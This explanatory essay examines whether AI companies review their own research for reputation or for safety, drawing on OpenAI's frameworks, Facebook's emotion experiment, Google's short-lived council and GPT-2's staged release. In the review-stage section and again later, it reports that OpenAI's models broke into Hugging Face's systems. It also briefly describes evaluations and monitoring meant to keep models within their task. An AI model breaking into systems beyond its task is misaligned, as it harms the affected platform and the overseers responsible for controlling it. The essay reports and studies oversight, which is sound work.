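# Why AI firms review their own research voluntarily, and whether it changes what they do

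## What internal review of AI research is

Internal review of AI research is a company's check of its own AI research for ethical problems and dangers, carried out by people it employs or appoints. The reviewers may look at a proposal before work starts, an experiment on volunteers, a model still in training, a paper before publication, or a product before release. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all set up bodies to do some of this work, though no law required them to when they began.

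Why a company would voluntarily review its own research is open to dispute. It may have a reputation motive, which is to avoid losses to itself from bad publicity, political hostility, or the departure of customers or staff. Or it may have a safety motive, which is to prevent harm to other people, whether or not anyone would trace the harm back to the company. With either motive, a company may set up a committee that prevents harm or one that achieves nothing.

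A fuller name for the practice is voluntary internal oversight. It is voluntary for the company, which chose the rules and can change them, but a researcher who works there may have no choice about submitting to review. The law now requires some of what companies began doing voluntarily. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet a California statute and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The company keeps a separate framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

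Review is internal when the company employs or appoints the reviewers, so a committee of outside professors counts if the company picked its members and wrote its charter. Some arrangements are borderline, such as when outside assessors work at a company's invitation but may reach entirely independent judgements. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began to let four outside organisations evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems on this basis. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under protocols for scope, disputes and publication.

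Oversight means that somebody outside the project team examines the work and can at least press for changes. The reviewer may be an ethics board, which *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. It may also be a group of safety specialists with a much narrower brief.

### Why most company research fell outside formal ethics review

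Universities in the United States have long had compulsory ethics review for studies of people. An institutional review board, or IRB, must approve such a study before it begins, under a set of regulations called the Common Rule that many federal agencies share. Whether the rule applies depends largely on public funding. In its *Policies and Procedures*, the US National Science Foundation advises anyone unsure how the rule applies to ask the agency that funds the study. A company that funds its own research usually has no such agency to answer to. In *Disrupting IRB*, a talk on how Microsoft Research built its own ethics review, Tsai (2015) pointed out that industry laboratories are not subject to the requirements that bind academia and may lack any review process. Critics of Facebook's emotional contagion experiment had also noticed this gap.

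Money is only part of the reason much AI research falls outside the Common Rule. The rule covers systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", in which researchers obtain information about living individuals. Much AI research uses text, images or activity logs that nobody can readily tie to a person, and human-subjects protections typically do not apply to such data. Data & Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data* presents this as reasonable for the older fields from which data science grew, except medical research, because technical measures had put real distance between people's lives and their data. Companies also change their products all the time and measure how users respond, and it is hard to say whether that is research or customer service. Culture Digitally's *When Science, Customer Service, and Human Subjects Research Collide.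 Now What?* discusses the awkward case in which one group tests a product while another studies the resulting data.

People paid to label training data raise a similar difficulty. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, describes an ongoing disagreement over whether these crowdworkers are research participants. The Association for Computational Linguistics separates annotators from human subjects in its checklist for authors, while other scholars consider labelling a form of participation that creates duties for the researcher. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, also measured how often AI papers mention ethics review. He had a language model read every paper from recent years of two large conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. About 9% involved collecting original data from people, and about a quarter of those reported independent ethical review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI).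 These papers come from universities as well as companies, and some authors may have had a review and not mentioned it, so the figures are better evidence of weak reporting habits than of how many studies went unreviewed.

Wider IRB coverage would still have left out most of what worries people about AI. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, observe that IRBs concentrate on what a study does to its participants, during the research or after it, and much less on what others later do with the results. A team could train a model that helps a bomb-maker without involving any research participants, and an IRB would have little to examine. Companies that wanted such projects reviewed had to invent the procedure themselves.

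### Five points at which a company can review a project

Suppose a team at a large AI company wants to build a savings coach, a chatbot that persuades adults to put money aside each month. The team plans to train one of the company's existing models further on old customer conversations and try it on two thousand volunteers. Before selling the product, the team would write a paper about which arguments worked best, and those findings would also be useful to swindlers.

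The company can intervene when the team asks for approval. Research managers, perhaps with an ethics board, see a proposal that sets out the aim, the data, the partners and the likely customers. Changes are easy to make at this stage, but the reviewers have to guess at the dangers because there are no results yet. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could test a proposed project against the company's published principles, or argue for different research priorities. Boards in this position tend to advise. Microsoft's AI ethics committee, AETHER, had the task of advising the company's leadership on "the challenges and opportunities presented by AI innovations". Under that kind of arrangement, the people who control the budget still decide whether the savings coach goes ahead.

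Reviewers next consider the volunteers and the customer conversations, where the company can borrow most directly from universities, as Microsoft did. Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* dates the program to 2013 and describes it as an internal service that gives guidance, training and reviews to Microsoft teams whose academic research involves people or their data. Tsai's talk describes a submission system that her colleagues adapted for researchers who study the web. Reviewers want to know what the volunteers will go through, what they have agreed to and how the team will protect their data. The program also supports an IRB on the university model, in which researchers need approval before they start, so reviewers can decide whether a study goes ahead as well as give advice. Microsoft registered the IRB with the US health department in 2017. Microsoft Research still described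 the program in the same terms in June 2026.

However, the program's stated scope is academic research. If the savings coach were a Microsoft project and the team tried it on customers only to improve the product, the trial would seem to fall outside the program, though another part of the company might check it. McKee adds that commercial interests at any company can pull a research team away from what is best for its participants, and that a confidentiality agreement in dense legal language may discourage a volunteer from reporting a problem.

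A third opportunity for review comes during training and before the company's own staff use the model. Review at this stage matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, because such a model can do damage before any customer uses it if it works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself on the company's computers. The reviewers are likely to be safety and security specialists, who see test results and activity logs. OpenAI tightened this stage in 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that could block the model's use inside the company. They test, among other things, whether a model stays within the limits of its task. Such tests have more force than advice, although OpenAI wrote them and can change them. After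 the evaluations came a period of restricted use before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent. Monitoring software alerted people who could stop the model's work, and OpenAI paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards until it did.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as is done in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

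The fourth point is publication, when a company reviews the complete draft of a research paper before its authors may release it. For the savings coach, reviewers would have to weigh the scientific value of knowing which arguments persuade people against the help this knowledge would give fraudsters. Schuett and colleagues note that one AI company, Conjecture, has published its policy on findings that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. They expect that most AI companies have such a policy but keep it private. An ethics board can write the policy or judge individual papers, but it can block a paper only if the company has given it that authority.

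Conferences also review research, and no company controls that process. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require authors to discuss the wider consequences of their work, and reviewers could flag a submission on ethical grounds. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers and that the conference rejected four of them. The research was finished by then, whereas a company can act on the same concern months earlier, while the team can still change the experiment.

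The last point is release, and OpenAI's procedure for it is unusually explicit. Many developers of frontier models now publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how the company tests these models for dangerous abilities and what it does if it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, works from two documents. Staff first run automated tests on a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group uses this report to judge whether the model has reached the "High" threshold, meaning it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, or the "Critical" threshold, meaning it creates an unprecedented one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the test results are unclear, the group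 can ask for a deeper study, such as one by outside experts.

The second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how the harm could happen, what protects against it, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

OpenAI's advisory group can make recommendations but not decisions. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, may accept or reject the recommendations. The leadership may also act without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) set up to make recommendations to the full board, oversees the leadership.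 The committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

These rules date from April 2025, and the governance framework of May 2026 still gives the Safety Advisory Group a role in judging whether a model's risks are acceptable. The rules may not last much longer. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. The *Financial Times* had meanwhile reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The advisory group is separate from that team, and OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework when it released Astra in September.

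This procedure, though detailed, might barely apply to the savings coach. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it judged that the risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and it now deals with them through usage policies and investigations of misuse. When a team adapts a model that is below the High threshold, the adapted model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. The document OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators does include harmful manipulation, but the company describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing before it.

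DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee had a different remit. According to Schuett and colleagues (2023), it oversaw the company's human rights policy and had "played a key role" in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That role could have been anything from giving good advice to holding a veto. Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups that same year, so the committee may have changed since.

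### A body, its authority and its effect

That a company has a review board, that the board has authority, and that it has changed a decision are three separate claims. The first alone does not show that the board restrains the company.

Existence is the easiest of these to establish, since companies announce their boards. It is also the easiest for a company to arrange. Critics speak of ethics washing when a company uses ethics language or an ethics body to look responsible without changing its decisions. Authority depends on what the charter allows and whether people in the company respect it. A committee may have a formal veto while managers route difficult projects around it. Organisational researchers call this gap between formal rules and actual conduct decoupling. Conversely, a group that can only advise will shape every release if the chief executive always takes its advice. Schuett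 and colleagues similarly argue that the value of an ethics board that advises a company's directors depends heavily on whether the directors take risk seriously and are willing to act.

Effect is the hardest to show, because it requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the review. Suppose the savings coach goes on sale, but the team never used the old customer conversations to train it, and the company credits its ethics committee. The committee may deserve the credit, or the lawyers may have ruled out the conversations a month earlier. Comparing companies with and without committees is little help by itself, because companies that were already careful may be the ones that set up committees (a selection effect). A committee that has never refused anything may still have influence, because researchers who expect a refusal may redesign or drop a project before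 submitting it, and the minutes would not record the change.

Outsiders rarely see the records of internal reviews. OpenAI has promised to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation on a model's capabilities. For major releases, OpenAI has also promised to publish an account of the tests and its reasons for going ahead, which it may shorten or redact. The promise to publish does not explicitly cover advice that the leadership rejected.

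## The case that review mainly protects a firm's reputation

People who hold this view argue that an AI developer reviews its research mainly to protect its reputation. It needs customers who trust it, staff who could easily find work elsewhere, and governments that leave it fairly free to operate. A public scandal threatens all of these, whereas harm that nobody traces to the company does it little damage. An internal review gives critics evidence that somebody responsible is examining the research, and since the company writes the rules, it never has to give up a project it badly wants. The reviewers may be sincere and some of their advice may be good, but on this view the company pays for them because having them improves its image.

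The most familiar evidence is timing. Critics point out that companies tend to set up a review after a scandal, when the research may be years old. Facebook and Google are two well-known examples. A company that wanted above all to prevent harm would presumably set one up as soon as its research could do harm.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In June 2014 the journal *PNAS* published an experiment by Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had both worked on it at Cornell University. They tested whether people catch moods from their friends' posts. For a week in January 2012 they changed which friends' posts 689,003 users saw in the Facebook News Feed. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one matching word from a standard list. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had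 a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out on a given viewing. Control groups lost a similar share of their posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a drop of about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were so small that detecting them required a sample of hundreds of thousands of people.

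The anger that followed was largely about consent. The paper said users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell's IRB had decided the project fell outside its program because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. In July the journal's editor-in-chief responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

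Facebook apologised for how it had communicated the study. In October its chief technology officer gave a fuller response. Schroepfer (2014), in *Research at Facebook*, wrote that the company had been "unprepared for the reaction" and should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment. He added that the research would have benefited from review by a wider and more senior group. Under new guidelines, work on particular groups of people, work on deeply personal matters such as emotions, and collaborations with academics would all go through an enhanced review before they began. The review panel would include engineers, lawyers, senior researchers, and privacy and policy staff.

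*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the more detailed procedure the company had by 2016. An employee first had to propose any study to a research lead, a specialist in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product tests, such as a change in the colour of a button. More sensitive proposals went to a group of five, and the research began only when all five agreed that the benefits, which could include benefits to Facebook, were clear and that the team had dealt with the possible downsides.

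The timing fits the reputational explanation. Facebook could have known everything about the experiment in January 2012, and the main thing that changed in June 2014 was that the public knew too. Concern about publicity also explains the guideline on academic partners better than concern about harm does. A professor's involvement makes publication more likely but does not make an experiment more dangerous to users. It may also mean sharing data outside the company, which would be a good reason for closer review. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, the five reviewers were all employees, and their fields included communications as well as law, ethics and policy. Benton's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016) adds that the company declined to name them.

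Other details fit this explanation less well. Kramer told his critics in 2014 that Facebook's review practices had already improved a lot since the experiment, so some form of review was in place before the new rules. Those rules covered internal work as well as research the company might publish. Any one member of the review group can hold up a study, which is more formal power than a group that exists for show would need, although Jackman doesn't say how many studies the group stopped or changed.

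Outside opinion was mixed. The Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, published doubts about whether the lawyers and policy staff on the first panel had any training in research ethics, and whether a researcher could appeal against an arbitrary refusal. EPIC (2014), a privacy group that had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Facebook's experiment, nonetheless judged that the guidelines had improved the company's research process, though it still had questions about advertising companies that test on people.

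*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit* about Facebook's experiment, suggests that the debate over the experiment may have helped bring about the company's review process. It also reports the argument that companies never stopped running experiments of this kind and only stopped talking about them. This is the most damaging possibility. A company that cared only about its reputation would behave this way, and outsiders could not easily check whether it did.

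### Google's external council

Google published its principles for AI in June 2018, after an employee revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to develop software that analyses drone footage. On March 26, 2019, it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of outsiders who would advise on the hardest cases under those principles. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight members, including a philosopher, a privacy researcher, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions.

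One council member withdrew within a week. Google staff started a petition to remove James over her views on gay and transgender people, Time reported, and nearly 2,500 of them eventually signed it. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and ended it before it had ever met.

Many critics thought ATEAC, Google's ethics council, would have achieved little had it survived. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected the views of about a dozen specialists. Several wanted a board with authority to reject projects, which ATEAC lacked. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could alter the course of research. Jake Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, thought companies were comfortable with the daily work of finding and reducing bad consequences,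 for instance with a tool that detects bias, but terrified of deciding whether a whole product line should exist.

The council's closure is stronger evidence of Google's motive than its creation. Google would still have needed advice on facial recognition on April 4, so closing the council is easier to explain if Google mainly wanted approval, which the council could no longer provide. Google could also have had a practical reason, because a council that had lost a member and outraged part of the workforce may have been unable to do useful work. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

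The best evidence against the view that review mainly protects a firm's reputation comes from a member of ATEAC, Google's AI advisory council. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) writes that the council was to spend a whole day at its first meeting testing a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. The employees she spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. They told her they had picked people who knew things Google did not and who would speak bluntly. Bryson denies that ATEAC was an ethics board and says nobody meant it to have executive control of the company. She believed that the public, including the minorities in whose name critics attacked the council, would be less safe without it.

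Bryson had agreed to serve, so she had some reason to defend the project, and the employees she met may not have been the ones who decided to end it. Still, a company gets little public credit for spending a day on the details of an internal policy, so her account suggests that the council was not purely a publicity exercise. Perhaps the staff who designed the council wanted to prevent harm and the executives who closed it wanted to stop the bad press.

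### How a review can survive without changing much

A company might keep a review committee for years even if the committee had little effect, and its executives need not be cynical to do so. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many offices and procedures that are only loosely connected to daily work. The conventional answer was that formal structure helps people coordinate complicated tasks. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations also adopt the things modern societies expect a proper organisation to have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these shared expectations myths because people take them for granted without checking that they work. They argue that an organisation that conforms to them appears responsible and attracts money and support more easily, so it is more likely to survive whether or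 not the procedures do any good.

General rules fit particular cases badly, and following them takes time. An organisation would lose legitimacy if it dropped its rules, but enforcing them strictly would disrupt its work. It therefore keeps the formal structure, lets staff do what the job requires, and avoids looking too closely at whether the two match, a practice known as decoupling. Close inspection would only put the mismatch on record, so inspection becomes ceremonial too. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

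The theory applies best where results are hard to judge, and Meyer and Rowan give research and development units as an example. AI review fits well because its success means that harm does not happen, which is hard to measure. Companies could also copy the university institutional review board (IRB), a respected model. If the theory holds for these companies, their committees should look similar on paper but differ widely in practice, and the companies should seldom publish evidence of whether the committees work.

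Meyer and Rowan are less critical of decoupling than many people who borrow their idea. They describe the good faith that such ceremonies generate as "in no way fraudulent" and take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly. They note that staff who publicly support a procedure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. A sincere company could end up with a decoupled review as easily as a cynical one.

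Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed a related idea, symbolic compliance, from the history of employment discrimination in the United States. Civil rights law forbade discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures as visible signs of compliance, but they could do so and still hire and promote people much as before. Courts came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. The similar risk in AI is that lawmakers will adopt companies' own review procedures as the legal standard before anyone has established that they prevent harm.

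In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), the accounting professor Michael Power distinguishes primary from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation over it. Power argues that public life has become quicker to assign blame, so professionals and organisations put more and more effort into the secondary risk. They add controls and keep records that show they followed them. People then worry about being caught out by the system and have less time for the danger it was meant to address. He gives the everyday example of university references, which have become so cautious that employers learn little from them.

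In the savings coach case from the previous section, the primary risk is that swindlers learn which arguments persuade people to hand over their money. The secondary risk is a newspaper story about the company that taught them. A reviewer who focuses on the newspaper story might ask for a softer title and a paragraph on responsible use, but leave the list of effective arguments in the paper.

Reducing one of these risks can even increase the other. Power traces the modern concern with reputation to 1995, when Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea. Campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations, especially in Germany, and Shell lost money. A reviewer concerned only with Shell's reputation would have rejected sea disposal, even though, according to Power, it had been calculated to be the least harmful option for the environment.

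Power's evidence for a general trend is thin. He began by looking through twenty years of accountancy magazines before throwing them out, and he calls the resulting observations impressionistic. He also objects to his own distinction, arguing that when most of a company's value lies in its brand, a threat to its reputation is a threat to the business, so managing that threat is rational. This suggests that such a company is not wasting its effort, but it does not show that the effort protects anyone else.

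### The ethics-washing critique

Critics of ethics washing accuse companies of using ethics to avoid legal constraints. The title of a 2018 essay by Ben Wagner calls ethics an escape from regulation. Green (2021) makes the fullest version of the case in *Technology Ethics in Action*, arguing that companies publish principles so general that almost any conduct is compatible with them, and that their ethics boards cannot veto projects. Attention falls on the choices of individual engineers, who have little say over strategy, rather than on the business model. The company can then call itself ethical and tell legislators that it has the problem under control. Green's examples include Google's screening of research papers on sensitive topics. More recently, critics have pointed to AI developers' retreat from promises to pause dangerous training.

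Green's point about vetoes is too sweeping, since according to Facebook, every member of its review group had to agree before a sensitive study could start. As evidence of motive, he cites filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft told investors that products people consider unethical could damage the company's reputation and finances. The filings show that executives see a reputational risk. However, companies use these filings to list dangers to shareholders, so the warning would appear even if executives worried just as much about harm to everyone else.

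Employees' accounts are more revealing. Green cites an ethnography of people who do ethics work in Silicon Valley companies, which found that showing how seriously a company takes ethics could matter more than real changes to a product, and that staff felt pressure to align ethical principles with sources of revenue. One senior researcher explained that colleagues will ignore an ethics procedure if they see it as a roadblock with no value, because nothing obliges them to follow it. People at workshops routinely presented ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. One outside researcher, who had worked with Twitter on a stalled effort against harassment, had the impression that the company cared more about deflecting criticism than about the harassment.

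Two other witnesses had seen industry influence outside the companies. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where 4 of the 52 members were ethicists. His task was to draft "red lines" that no AI application should cross, but industry representatives had them removed. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, worked in an AI ethics group there and with the Partnership on AI, a coalition that large technology companies founded. He concluded that talk of "ethical AI" served an effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technologies. Some readers objected that he had ignored the many scholars and activists who use ethics to expose harm. Several prominent critics of the industry sided with him and said they did not regard their own work as "AI ethics". Both accounts are good evidence about lobbying but bear less directly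 on internal review, since a company may oppose a law and still let its own reviewers stop a project.

Elettra Bietti, a contributor to the same special issue, warns against the opposite mistake, which she calls ethics bashing: dismissing all ethical work because companies have abused the word. She looks for a middle ground, in which that abuse is a reason to examine what a given ethics body does, not to condemn every one. Green also accepts that some people inside these companies want meaningful change. Dismissing all company ethics work can also discourage real review, because a company that expects the same criticism whether its committee is real or decorative has less reason to pay for a real one.

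### A second explanation for the timing

When a company starts reviewing its research after a scandal, the timing doesn't show whether it had known of the danger and not cared, or hadn't known. It helps to ask what the company learned from the scandal. Facebook learned almost nothing in 2014 about emotional harm to its users, because its researchers already had the results and the effect was tiny. But it did learn that many people consider a secret experiment on their feelings wrong, however small the effect. A company might act on that out of respect for its users or fear of more bad publicity, and Schroepfer's statement is compatible with both.

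The pattern may also look stronger than it is, because journalists are more likely to write about a review that follows a scandal than about one that nobody demanded. Microsoft Research dates its ethics program to 2013, the year before the contagion study appeared. A fair test would need the founding dates of review bodies at many companies, including little-known ones.

A single incident with a frontier model can both cause a scandal and reveal a danger. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, OpenAI got bad publicity and proof that its safeguards were inadequate. Stricter tests before internal use were a sensible response to either, so nobody could tell from their timing which mattered more to OpenAI.

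Fear of scandal can also lead to real precautions. If a Facebook manager who cared only about headlines had received the proposal for the contagion study in 2011, that manager might well have insisted on asking users for their consent, which would have given them the choice that critics later said they deserved. But the public learned of the experiment from the published paper, so the manager could have avoided the headlines just as well by approving the study and forbidding publication.

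## The case that review mainly addresses safety

The opposing view is that review mainly addresses safety. Before they had customers or much of a reputation to lose, some AI developers believed that advanced AI could kill people on a large scale or escape human control, and that the people building it would see the danger first. Someone who believes this has an obvious reason to examine new models closely, hold back the ones that look dangerous and persuade competitors to do the same. Review may also bring good publicity, but on this view the developer would want it done even if nobody else knew about it.

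### Founders who already feared AI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with the stated mission of building safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2018 its charter predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share risky work, no other prominent AI laboratory was arguing this in public. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2018, and AI researchers expected one another to publish freely, so the prediction was more likely to annoy other researchers than to please customers.

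Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had helped write the 2019 announcement in which OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-2 and warned about its misuse.

Founders who fear AI can respond to that fear in different ways. When OpenAI began, its co-founder Elon Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", nearly the opposite of what the charter predicted three years later. Founders also come to share control with investors and managers who may not have the same fears. And the argument explains little about Microsoft or Facebook, whose founders were not worried about advanced AI when they started.

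### Rules for harms that had caused no scandal

Frontier safety frameworks mostly cover dangers other than those that had already embarrassed AI companies, which suggests that companies did not write them mainly to avoid embarrassment. Microsoft, for instance, had withdrawn and apologised for Tay, a Twitter chatbot that trolls had manipulated into posting offensive messages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, and the dangers that come up most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September, when no AI company had yet faced a scandal over a biological weapon.

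The companies' first explanations were also about disasters that had not happened. Anthropic said its 2023 policy was for catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon. OpenAI complained that December that the scientific study of catastrophic risks had fallen far behind. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it wanted to detect dangerous abilities before they could do severe harm, and that it didn't think current models had them yet.

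The versions in force at the end of 2025 kept much of this language. Anthropic wanted its safeguards to "mitigate risk to acceptable levels", OpenAI set thresholds for "meaningful increases in risk of severe harms", and Google DeepMind looked for abilities that "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". By 2026 there was also a legal reason for such rules, because the California statute and European code behind OpenAI's governance framework call for them. Anthropic has also changed the commitments in its policy. A framework from 2023 is therefore better evidence of motive than one from 2026, even where the two give nearly the same reasons.

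The early adopters are also better evidence than the later ones, because the later ones had governments to satisfy after sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Some of the later frameworks are closer to ordinary business concerns, such as Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

Talking about catastrophe could still benefit a company by making its product sound powerful. A disaster traced to a model might also ruin the company that built it, so even selfish executives would have a reason to look for dangers in advance. But the frameworks are hard to explain if companies only ever respond to the last scandal.

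### What insiders can see, and their power to object

OpenAI staff were trying out versions of GPT-2 during 2018, months before anyone outside the company could have reviewed it. Once a paper appears, other laboratories can start copying its method. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) calls researchers "the leading experts on their own work" and urges research leaders to consider harmful consequences well before publication. A developer that took the danger seriously would therefore want reviewers inside the company, whatever it thought of outside regulation.

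This is a good reason to have internal review, though it doesn't show that any particular company acted on it. Insiders also have gaps in their knowledge. Many of the researchers the Partnership consulted felt responsible for the effects of their work but ill-equipped to do anything about them. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that the company was talking to disinformation specialists because nobody in the AI community "has a clue" how to think about a model's use in toppling governments in East Africa.

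Researchers who care about safety can also press their employer, and if that fails they can leave. A company that has spent years assembling a team has good reason to listen. Google published its AI principles after a revolt by its employees. In late 2020 several safety researchers left OpenAI to start what became Anthropic. Shevlane reports that many onlookers inferred that these researchers thought OpenAI's commercial incentives conflicted with reducing risk, but notes that the researchers had not publicly criticised the company.

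Staff pressure is probably the most practical of these arguments and the hardest to assign to either safety or reputation. If an executive keeps a strict review only because the best researchers would otherwise resign, the researchers have a safety motive and the executive has a reputation motive. The review may be just as strict whichever motive is behind it, but it could weaken if the worried researchers left or if replacements became easy to find.

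Employers also have leverage over what their researchers publish. One doctoral student told Shevlane that a laboratory paying someone $200,000 a year can insist on its publication rules, whereas universities are too scattered to impose any. A company can use that power to enforce caution, but it could also use it to silence an employee who raises a concern.

### GPT-2, the early test case

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given a few lines about scientists discovering unicorns in the Andes, it could write a plausible news report that included an invented biologist. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model because people might use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It released a technical paper and the smallest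 of four versions, but withheld the other three, the training data and the training code.

The larger versions, which had more parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), came out in stages over nine months. During that time, other groups built similar models.

| 2019 | Released by OpenAI | Released by others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters | Smaller versions of Grover, a fake-news generator, with training code (University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI) |
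| August | 774 million parameters | A copy of the largest GPT-2 (two students at Brown University) |
| September | | A 1.6-billion-parameter model (Salesforce), and the largest Grover |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters | |

The delay lasted nine months, but Shevlane estimates that a malicious user could have downloaded something comparable to the full model after four to seven. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the last version.

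OpenAI did use the time for research, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), written mostly by people who worked at the company, reports the results. The company gave four outside groups access to the larger versions under negotiated agreements. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story, picked the most readable results and showed them to people. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' articles credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for genuine *Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller gap in credibility between the two largest versions than between the 355- and 774-million-parameter ones, which suggested that the last release would add less risk than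 the one before it.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model's output quickly came to reflect their ideology. OpenAI's researchers built a detector that identified text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. A simpler detector was 88% accurate on the smallest version but only 74% on the largest, compared with 50% for guessing, so machine-written text was likely to become harder to detect as models grew.

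The company also watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the people involved showed little technical skill. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention to the announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have given some people the idea. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe.

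These findings suggest that the immediate danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, at least from amateurs. They don't show that the delay prevented any harm, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. The research was also thin. According to Cameron, a colleague pointed out in April that OpenAI was "nowhere near" having enough of it to make good decisions. And the company chose who could take part. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access in a staged release, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

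### Publicity or precaution

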